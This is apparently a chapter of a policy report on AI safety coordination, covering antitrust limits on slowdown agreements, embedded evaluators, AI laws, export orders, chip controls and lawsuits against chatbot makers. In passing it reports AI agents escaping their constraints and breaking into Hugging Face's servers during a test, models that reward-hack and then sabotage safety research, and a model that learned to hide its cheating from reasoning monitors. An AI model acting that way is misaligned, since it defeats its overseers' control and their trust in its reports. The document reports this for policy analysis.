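The section covers only agreements. A company may slow down alone, as OpenAI did twice, even if it hopes others will follow. Courts also generally protect competitors who jointly ask the government for a law.

Two developers that tell each other how their models cheated a grader give up very little competition, because each can still train as fast as it likes. But if they agree that neither will release a stronger model before June, they stop competing on quality, which is much of what their customers pay for. A court might treat that agreement as a limit on output.

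A safety motive might not protect AI developers who agree to limit the pace of development. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered a professional society that forbade its members to compete on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous engineering. The court refused to weigh that argument, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition and a defendant could not claim that competition itself was harmful. The case for limiting the pace of AI development is similar, since it rests on the claim that racing makes AI unsafe. Developers could argue instead that a common safety standard helps competition by making customers more willing to buy, though this would be a better defence of a testing standard than of a limit on pace.

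### Routes that already exist

Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room to work together than the debate over an exemption suggests. Miller notes that the existing routes offer different degrees of protection. The table lists four under American law.

| Route | How it works | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
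| Business review letter | companies describe a plan, and the Justice Department tells them whether it currently intends to sue | private lawsuits, and a later change of mind by the department |
| FTC advisory opinion | the Federal Trade Commission gives its view of a planned agreement | private lawsuits, and a later change of mind by the commission |
| Standards body | an organisation that notifies the government of its work faces only ordinary damages, and courts apply the rule of reason | the companies that take part, which do not share the organisation's protection |
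| Research joint venture | companies that notify the government of a joint project get the same protection | most agreements that restrict a member's separate research |

These routes suit work such as sharing safety findings, building common tests and writing minimum standards. They are much less useful for limiting the pace of AI development, because the law on joint ventures protects research that companies do together, and such a limit would restrict the research that each does alone. A favourable letter from the Justice Department would not have prevented four subscribers from suing.

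### The dispute over an exemption

Amodei asked for a narrow exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that by October AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad one that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The argument for an exemption is essentially the same as Prince's, except that in September 2026 the government did not want to restrain the companies itself.

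Opponents see the request as a way to protect the leading companies. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls it a ruse. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. The company had just had two profitable quarters and was preparing to go public. If every developer slows down equally, the leader keeps its lead for longer. But Altman and Elon Musk, whose companies were behind, responded favourably. That makes it less likely that the proposal was a trick by Anthropic against its largest rivals, though all of them might benefit from holding off newcomers.

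The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning building a barrier against competitors. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the FTC, doubted companies' sincerity in asking for safety regulation while also seeking permission to agree on limits among themselves. The two requests are compatible, since a rule and an agreement can each bind every rival. But companies write the terms of their own agreements, so they have more to gain from an antitrust exemption than from regulation.

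Congress faced a similar choice in 1969, when cigarette makers asked for an antitrust exemption to withdraw their broadcast advertising together. Congress banned the advertising instead. Amodei (2026) has since asked for legislation too. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, outlines legislation that would include a speed limit on AI's automation of its own development. Asking for a law that would bind his own company is better evidence of sincerity than asking for permission to negotiate, although he has so far published only an early outline.

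The administration has encouraged the companies to cooperate. On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his preferred term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

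The president's signature does not make the meetings lawful. In 1940 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from oil companies that had bought surplus petrol to support its price. The companies argued that federal officials had known about and approved the scheme, but the court held that officials' approval gave no immunity unless Congress had authorised them to grant it.

In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether agreements to slow AI for safety should get special protection. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. One warned that companies have long used safety as an excuse for standards that restricted competition. Another thought Congress should regulate the developers directly. At least one would accept an exemption for explicit coordination.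 The Chamber chose the experts, withheld their names and did not say how many held each view, so the survey is only a rough guide to opinion in the field.

The experts also disagreed about the law. Several thought courts could already use the rule of reason to distinguish genuine safety cooperation from a cartel. One objected that the *Professional Engineers* decision may forbid courts to weigh safety against lost competition at all. If that expert is right, guidance can reassure companies that want to share findings, but it cannot legalize an agreement to limit the pace of development. Congress would have to exempt such agreements or limit the pace itself.

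### The car makers' agreements as a test

The best evidence for opponents of an exemption comes from the car industry. The American makers' alleged agreement on exhaust controls and the German makers' agreement on diesel tanks both limited cleaner technology, which harmed the people who breathed the exhaust.

Unlike the agreements in the car cases, an agreement on the pace of AI development would limit the capabilities that customers pay for, to protect everyone else. The car cases therefore do not show that such an agreement would harm the public, but they do show that competitors can use joint technical work to hide collusion.

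The AI developers could still end up with an agreement like the car makers'. Suppose they agree to test for at least four weeks before release. Competition can still improve safety if each company remains free to test for longer and to advertise that it does. But if they also agree not to test for longer than four weeks, the most careful company has to do less testing. An agreement to release new safety techniques only when everyone is ready would repeat what the Justice Department accused the American car makers of in 1969.

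Officials could ask whether each term in an AI agreement leaves every company free to do better, which is mainly what the European Commission asked about the German makers' other joint work. That would be more useful than asking about motives, which are hard to prove. Publishing the terms would let outsiders check them.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Firms could still break an agreement that an exemption had made legal. In the earlier example with two firms, a firm that broke an agreement to stop gained 2 in each round until its rival noticed, and lost 3 in each round afterwards. If the rival takes *k* rounds to notice, and each firm values a round at a fraction *d* of the one before, the agreement holds only when *d*ᵏ is at least 0.4.

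Suppose a round is one month, and each developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance each month that the race will end, so that *d* is 0.9. The bargain holds if the others discover a breach within eight months (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43), but not if they take nine (0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39). The figures depend on invented profits, but a breach is more tempting the longer a company can hide it.

Amodei wants embedded evaluators partly for this reason. Bank regulators sometimes station supervisors inside a bank, and he proposes that evaluators similarly have an employee's continuing access. They would check whether a company was keeping its commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. In October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given this access to six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic cannot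 veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

In November OpenAI announced its own arrangements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire each work within a scope they have agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

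Companies have legitimate secrets, and a report that revealed an unfixed security flaw could help an attacker. But limits on what evaluators can publish, and when, matter more if an agreement depends on their reports. If publication is delayed, rivals learn of a breach later. The details rivals would most need, such as how fast a company is training its next model, are also the ones the company has most reason to call confidential. One solution would be for evaluators to tell every party only whether a company has kept to the agreement, without explaining how its training works. That could also reduce the antitrust risk, because competitors would not be exchanging their plans.

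### What an AI counterpart to INPO would need

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded a joint safety body, the Frontier Model Forum, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The forum publishes advice on testing models and helps pay for outside safety research. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats, worrying capabilities and weaknesses in their models. INPO, the nuclear operators' institute, similarly passed lessons from each plant's failures to all the others, but it also inspected and graded every plant, which the forum was not set up to do.

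As written, the White House accord is more demanding than the chemical makers' certification, which covered only management systems. Each company should have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of directors that receives the reports. The outside evaluator should assess whether the controls work.

| | INPO | AI developers in December 2026 |
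|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | permanent staff, and experts from other operators | outside evaluators that each company chooses |
| Who sees the results | the other chief executives, the insurer and, for serious problems, the regulator | the company's own directors and, at Anthropic and OpenAI, the public after any redactions |
| Who can punish | the insurer and the regulator | nobody, under the accord |
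| Who stays outside | no company that runs a reactor | Chinese developers, and every other company that has not signed |

Some of INPO's advantages would carry over to AI. Only a few companies train the most capable models, so their chief executives could meet in one room, as the heads of the nuclear utilities did. The companies also share a reputation, and Amodei has urged every frontier developer to act as though the Hugging Face break-in had happened to it.

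AI developers would find peer inspection harder to copy. Electric utilities could lend engineers to one another because most did not compete. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inside Anthropic would learn things that OpenAI could use, and the exchange might violate competition law. Independent evaluators avoid that problem, but they depend on the companies for access. A company that dislikes its evaluator's findings might choose a more agreeable evaluator next time, unless someone else makes the choice.

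The lack of a penalty is a bigger weakness. A company that ignores the White House accord faces embarrassment, but no fine or loss of insurance. An AI institute could publish comparative grades without any new law, which would at least increase the embarrassment. To do more, it would need an insurer or a regulator that acted on its findings. Even INPO could not get the Peach Bottom plant's managers replaced until the federal regulator had closed the plant.

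### Developers outside the agreement

INPO could expect every reactor operator to join, but an agreement among American AI developers would leave out Chinese companies. Those companies make the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Once a company publishes a model, no institute can recall the copies or make users keep the safeguards.

Outsiders also limit what an agreement can achieve, because the members can delay the most advanced models only by the length of their lead, however much they slow down. Suppose the leading outsider is six months behind and keeps going at full speed. If the members slow to half their usual speed, the outsider catches up after twelve months. In that year the members make six months' worth of progress, so the agreement delays the most advanced models by six months. If the members stop completely, the outsider catches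 up after six months, and the delay is the same.

This calculation is probably too pessimistic, because companies that are behind learn from the leaders' models and would slow down when they had less to copy. Restrictions on selling advanced chips to China could also lengthen the lead. Amodei supports those restrictions, and his plan relies on an agreement with China as its third step. In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would let the two governments warn each other, but it would not limit how fast either country's developers work.

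## Binding rules and safer substitutes for frontier AI

An agreement among American developers would bind only the companies that signed it, but a law can bind every company that sells in a market, including those that would rather not sign. The European Union and California have such laws in force, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. The American government runs a voluntary scheme but has also blocked a model outright.

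| Rule | Whom it binds | Main requirements | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, enforced since August 2026 | any company offering a general-purpose model in the EU, with extra duties for the most capable models | test models, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents, keep models secure | 3 per cent of the previous year's worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more |
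| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations; most duties fall on those with revenue above $500 million | publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | much the same companies | much the same, but report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
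| American pre-release framework, 2026 | companies that volunteer | give the government access up to 30 days before release | none known |

### Europe's AI Act and the research exemption

The AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, according to European Commission guidance. The table lists the duties that artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* sets out for models that could cause large-scale harm. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes powers that escalate from demanding documents to evaluating a model directly. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the office can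 also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It prefers to talk to companies first, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents are the first test of these powers. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests. Formal investigations could open in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission says only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

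The companies may have a defence because, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, the act exempts models that developers use for research and development before putting them on the market. Some lawyers argue that the break-ins fall outside the law because they happened during testing. But Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. If the lawyers are right, the act does not cover the stage at which the most serious known incidents began.

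### California and New York

SB 53 (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires large developers to write and follow their own safety frameworks. This makes voluntary promises enforceable but not necessarily strict. A company can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A framework would also seem to comply if it let the company relax its safeguards if a rival relaxed its own.

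The Hugging Face break-in might not have been a reportable incident in California. The law lists four kinds of critical incident. Two require a death or injury, and a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside tests designed to elicit that behaviour, and only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents got around controls during a test of their hacking ability, so lawyers could disagree about whether the fourth kind applies.

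New York's law, the State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies most of these definitions. It also creates an office to oversee large developers and requires them to pay the office's costs.

Both states reduced their penalties before the laws took effect. California legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to a State Assembly analysis. New York also lowered its maximums, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. An earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have tied penalties to the cost of the computing power. They could have reached 10 per cent of that cost for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

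### The American framework and the June export order

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which developers show the government their most advanced models before release. The LessWrong post *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* points out that an earlier draft proposed a 90-day review, which the final order cut to 30 days. The order disclaims mandatory licensing. Just Security argues that Trump could not lawfully have imposed licensing unless a new or existing law allowed it.

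On 12 June the Commerce Department invoked existing export-control law, which restricts the supply of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the result as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew that model and a more powerful version until 1 July. Later in June, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to customers the government had vetted. The company said this should not become the "long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

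Think tanks on both the left and the right concluded that the scheme was not really voluntary. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it involuntary licensing in practice. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* added that the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it.

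### Are the penalties large enough?

In August 2026 Anthropic was earning revenue at a rate of $65 billion a year, more than seven times its rate at the end of 2025, according to a Bloomberg report that Kahn (2026) summarises in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*. The European Commission's *Article 101* bases the maximum fine on revenue from the previous financial year, so the maximum for a company growing this quickly can lag well behind its current revenue.

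| Maximum penalty | Amount | Time Anthropic needs to take in that much, at $65 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| EU fine based on a year with $65 billion of revenue | $1.95 billion | 11 days |
| EU fine imposed in 2026, based on 2025 revenue | less than $280 million | about a day and a half |
| New York, later violation | $3 million | 24 minutes |
| California, one violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |

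To test whether the European fine would be large enough to make monitoring worthwhile, suppose the Commission decided that the AI Act required developers to monitor their agents, and that a developer with $65 billion of revenue spent $10 billion a year on computing power for those agents. At OpenAI's estimate of 20 per cent extra, monitoring would cost $2 billion a year. Even if the developer were certain to pay the maximum fine of $1.95 billion, that would be slightly less than it saved in one year by not monitoring. With a one in four chance of the maximum fine, the expected penalty would be about $490 million. The developer would therefore save money by not monitoring, whatever its rivals did, as in the two-firm table when the penalty is 1.

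Taking a model off the European market could cost more. If the developer earned a fifth of its revenue in Europe, two months without sales there would cost it about $2.2 billion. But Article 93 only lets the Commission request a withdrawal, and a developer that refused would risk another fine with the same ceiling.

The state penalties are far too small to change a company's choice by themselves. The American match tax, by contrast, was roughly ninety times what a maker could save by using white phosphorus. A company might still obey the state laws to avoid a public lawsuit by the attorney general, and outsiders can check its conduct against documents the laws make available.

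The voluntary framework has no known fine, yet the June export order was probably the most expensive measure so far. Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days. If those models would otherwise have earned a tenth of the company's revenue, at May's annual rate of $47 billion, it lost about $245 million in sales. A loss that large matters to a developer, but a developer can avoid a penalty only if it knows what is penalized. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes American policy as a series of interventions without clear rules. A company might therefore try to win over officials instead of improving its safeguards.

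### Amodei's proposal for mandatory testing

Two days before the export order, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, asked for a law. He explained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that he had previously favoured laws requiring only disclosure, because nobody knew what form the dangers would take and early rules might miss them. He changed his mind after Anthropic's Mythos Preview model showed that AI posed a serious threat to computer security.

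He compared AI models to aircraft, which American regulators must certify before they can carry passengers. Under his proposal, outside experts would have to test every model above a certain size for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the others. The government could block or reverse a release if the tests showed unacceptable risks. It could run the tests itself or license private testers, and the law would include protections against political favouritism. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* noted that the proposal went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

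In August, after Amodei defended his views on the social network X, David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, replied that a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He said models would face long waits for approval while China, which would not adopt the same limits, moved ahead. He also accused Anthropic of seeking rules that only it could easily follow. Amodei answered that many of the rules his company has favoured exempt smaller developers or less capable models.

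Parts of Amodei's own essay support Sacks. Amodei complains that new medicines typically spend seven or eight years in the regulatory process, and he admits that under a fixed list of safety rules, those that hardly matter could take up 95 per cent of a company's effort. A regulator that spent even six months on each model would delay products that soon go out of date.

But the administration was already delaying models, without published criteria or an obvious way to appeal. Without a testing law, companies may therefore face more orders like the one in June, which are just as slow and harder to predict. Kahn points out that restaurants and car makers still compete under safety rules, and that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content. The charge of self-interest is harder to dismiss, because a rich company can afford testing more easily than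 a new competitor just above the threshold. But strict limits on lead cleaned the air even though large refiners wanted them partly to hurt smaller rivals.

Amodei's June proposal has another weakness that Sacks did not mention. It would let the government stop a release, but that would not prevent harm during internal tests, such as the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A testing law would need to cover what developers do with models before releasing them.

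### What countries have promised one another

Sacks's point about China applies to any national rule. The Belgian match makers had the same worry in 1895 and would accept a ban only if other countries adopted one.

Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account referred to keeping AI under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that neither government had put this in a written statement. The talks therefore created no commitment that either country could hold the other to.

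Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security the same month. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* notes that the agreement sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

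On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to agree within a year on a global AI framework with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). His proposal is not yet binding.

None of these three efforts penalises a country for staying out. The Berne Convention closed its members' markets to poisonous matches, and the Montreal Protocol also stopped members from supplying CFCs to countries that had not joined. The AI Act resembles the Berne import ban, since a Chinese or American developer has to follow it to sell in Europe. Like that ban, it has little effect on what the developer sells elsewhere.

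### Chips as a trade measure

Advanced chips could be the supply that members withhold. In his June essay, Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chipmaking equipment with one another and deny them to adversaries. Its members would try to make joining attractive enough that every country eventually did.

Chips suit this purpose better than CFCs did in one respect. Many countries could make CFCs, but one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced machines for printing them. A handful of governments could therefore impose the restriction without persuading most of the world to join.

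Suppose unrestricted AI development is worth 14 to a country that can buy all the chips it wants, and development under a treaty's limits is worth 10. If the value of staying out falls in proportion to the supply of chips, the country does better by joining once outsiders can get less than about 71 per cent of the chips they want (10 ÷ 14).

| Share of wanted chips that outsiders can get | Country stays out | Country joins |
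|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 14 | 10 |
| 80 per cent | 11.2 | 10 |
| 60 per cent | 8.4 | 10 |
| 40 per cent | 5.6 | 10 |

Smuggling and domestic chip production both raise that share. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024. Unlike a country without CFCs, which could switch to a substitute that did the same job, a country without foreign chips has to make its own or fall behind. The restriction therefore gives China a strong reason to build its own chip industry, so the threat will probably weaken over time.

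Existing American chip controls also lack the incentives to join that the Montreal Protocol offered. A country could escape the trade ban on CFCs by joining the treaty, and poorer members got money to help them comply. Chip controls apply to China whatever it does about AI safety, so they may slow its developers but give its government no reason to accept limits. Countries could join Amodei's coalition, but they would also have to reject using AI for repression. China's government is unlikely to accept that condition, even if it would accept common safety tests. A treaty covering only safety would require less of China.

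### Whether anyone could detect a violation

Inspectors could probably find a very large training run, because it needs many thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, and the buildings are visible in satellite images. Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. Yonadav Shavit proposed in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) that chips save occasional snapshots of the model they are training. Inspectors would take a sample of chips and check their snapshots against the developer's records. To do this, inspectors would need to know who owns the chips and get access to them.

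Such a system could enforce a limit on the size of training runs. It would be much worse at showing that a developer had skipped its safety tests or turned off its monitoring, because neither changes the number of chips in use. Developers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, so governments would have to keep lowering the limit.

Scientists needed about six years to detect the illegal CFC-11 and see emissions fall again, and the ozone layer could withstand that delay. But AI models change substantially within months. Even OpenAI, with full access to its own systems, took nearly two months after the first signs to understand what its agents were doing.

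### Safer designs as substitutes

Rules were easier to pass when firms had a safer substitute to sell. For AI, the most ambitious substitute is a system that doesn't act. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues described one in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would have no goals of its own. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. The paper offers a design and a research plan, not a working system. Bengio set up a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop it.

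A system that only answers questions cannot do the work that customers increasingly pay for. Demand for coding tools, many of which act on their own, has driven much of Anthropic's growth. The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents would also become more capable than such systems, because they can choose what to try and learn from the results. A user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve a goal and carrying out the answers. No leading developer would profit from a rule that allowed only question-answering systems, since all of them sell agents.

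Bengio and his colleagues also suggest using Scientist AI as a guardrail. Before an agent acted, the system would estimate the chance of harm, and software would block the action if that chance was too high. Like a catalytic converter, the guardrail would be added to the product rather than replace it, so companies could keep selling agents, but at a higher cost. To assess the agent's plans well, the guardrail might need to be nearly as capable as the agent. A developer that could build one cheaply might gain from a law requiring it, as the large refiners did from limits on lead.

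Narrower systems already work. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and more than 200 million of its predictions have been published since 2021. Two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaFold can't break into a computer, but it also can't write a contract or fix a program, so a customer would need a separate system for each job. Nobody has built good narrow systems for most office work, and some narrow systems would still be dangerous, such as one that designed viruses. Google is probably the leading developer best placed to sell specialised models, but it also sells general ones and would probably lose more than it gained from a rule against general models.

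Changing how developers train models would give up less. In *MONA* (2025), Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind rewarded a model for each step an overseer approved of, rather than for the final score on the whole task. In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary training taught it to write easy tests that its programs could pass, but the new method did not. However, a model trained this way may never learn a good strategy that its overseer fails to recognise. The experiments were also much simpler than the work frontier models now do.

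Anthropic researchers tested an easier fix in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025). Models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to behave badly in other ways, such as sabotaging safety research. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable on those tasks, the wider bad behaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The model still cheated, so the method limits the damage without removing the cause. In an OpenAI experiment the same year, penalising a model for writing about cheating in its reasoning backfired, because the model learned to cheat without mentioning it.

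Unlike lead-free petrol, honest training could make the product better, since customers want a program that works, not one that only passes its tests. Developers therefore already have a commercial reason to pursue it, and mainly lack a reliable method. Since a law could not usefully require a method that does not exist yet, it could instead require developers to let outsiders use secret tasks to measure how often their models cheat, and to publish the results. The developer whose models cheat least would profit from that rule and so have a reason to support it.

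## Lawsuits, insurance and insiders' disclosures at AI companies

American courts can already make AI developers pay for harm, although Congress has not required them to test their models. Most of the important cases so far concern people who died after long conversations with chatbots.

### Suits over harm from chatbots

In October 2024, Megan Garcia brought the first major case, against Character.AI, an app whose users chat with invented characters. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide at 14. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) summarises Garcia's claim that a chatbot drew him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts. She also sued Google, which had licensed the company's technology and hired its founders.

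In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of Garcia's claims proceed. Character.AI had argued that the constitutional right to free speech covered its chatbots' output. The judge was not ready to accept this argument, and she treated the app as a product whose design could be defective. The parties settled without publishing the terms, and the case ended in October 2026.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They alleged that ChatGPT had isolated him from his family and helped him plan his death. They also alleged that OpenAI had squeezed months of planned safety tests into a week to release the model before a Google announcement. Proof of this would be better evidence that competition shortens testing than the press reports available so far. OpenAI denied responsibility. It said Adam had broken its terms of use and that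 ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

By June 2026 OpenAI faced more than 20 suits, according to *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026). That month Florida became the first state to sue the company, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to mass shootings and suicides. *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as States Open New Front* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that the suit makes ten consumer protection claims and seeks to hold Sam Altman personally liable. In September a federal judge returned the case to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

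Florida then asked for a temporary order that would keep minors off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). The state cited incidents in which OpenAI's systems had escaped their constraints and hacked other organisations' servers (Sutton, 2026, *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*). The order would bind only OpenAI, so its rivals could keep building new models, much as lending moved to firms that the bank regulators' guidance didn't cover.

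### The social media verdicts and Section 230

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google's YouTube had negligently designed their apps in ways that harmed a young woman, and awarded her $6 million. The day before, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about how safe its apps were for children. The New Mexico case was a consumer protection suit, like Florida's, and did not depend on a finding of defective design. Meta takes in about $200 billion a year, so $375 million is less than a day's revenue. The Los Angeles verdict may cost it more, because thousands of people have brought similar claims. Meta said it would appeal.

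Social media companies had long relied on Section 230, a 1996 law that stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what other people post. Someone libelled on a social network, for example, can sue the user who posted the libel but not the network. The Los Angeles plaintiff avoided this defence by suing over features the companies had built themselves, such as endless scrolling, rather than users' posts.

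People suing over chatbots have a simpler answer to a Section 230 defence, because the company's own model writes the text. Stan reports that courts have rejected the defence for chatbots, although Character.AI did not rely on it when it asked the judge to dismiss Garcia's case. The question is not fully settled, because users write the descriptions of many Character.AI characters, and a chatbot that quotes a web page repeats someone else's words. Section 230 is unlikely to matter when an agent breaks into a computer, since the lawsuit would not be about published content.

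These suits have probably changed products already. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s about thirteen months after Garcia sued, and OpenAI added parental controls about a month after the Raines sued. Regulators were also pressing both companies at the time, so the suits were not the only cause. Still, the response came much faster than in the asbestos industry. The harm appeared within months, and saved conversations showed whose product was involved, whereas insulation workers could never prove whose asbestos they had breathed.

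### What claimants can recover from Character.AI

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Operating costs were probably the larger problem. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), citing 404 Media, puts the company's computing costs at $10 million a month in 2025, while its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month.

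The lawsuits made Character.ai harder to rescue. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers*, quotes the company's banker explaining that "the litigation and regulatory overhang on Character was too great". Kentucky and Pennsylvania, which had taken legal action against the company, were among its largest unsecured creditors. Such creditors get paid only after any lender with a claim on particular assets.

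A rough sum shows how much money there might be for everyone with a claim.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cash at the time of filing | $59.4 million |
| Remainder of Disney's $20 million for a licence to the technology | $12.5 million |
| Cash from the winning bid for the app | $24.7 million |
| Losses until the planned closing date, at August's rate | about −$22 million |
| Left before legal fees and other costs of the bankruptcy | about $75 million |

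*Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney* (Rijo, 2026) gives the cash figure, and *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (The News International, 2026) gives the bid. Losses may have been lower than in August because most of the staff had left. If valid claims totaled $300 million, each claimant would get at most 25 cents on the dollar.

People who settled before the bankruptcy did better, since the company's insurers reimbursed it for some settlements. Someone who sues later cannot expect to collect from the buyer. The company is selling its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The contract signed in November also required a court order stating that the buyer is not liable for earlier "user interactions", as Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving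 chats without further consent*. A judge is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

An injured user could also never learn of the bankruptcy case. Character.ai says its roughly 163 million past and present users are not creditors, and it planned to inform them through its blog and app instead of by post or email (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors*). The user might have more success against a solvent defendant. The judge in Garcia's case had let claims against Google go ahead, and Kentucky has sued the founders as well as the company.

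The sale could also undo the safety improvements. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that 39 states and the District of Columbia asked for stronger age checks and the removal of characters posing as doctors or therapists. They warned that a buyer could lift the company's restrictions on children's chats because the company had adopted them voluntarily. Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026) reports that a draft sale contract included none of their nine conditions. The company has since said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the buyer is committed to maintaining its safety standards and will not receive the accounts of users under 18.

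### Punitive damages for near misses

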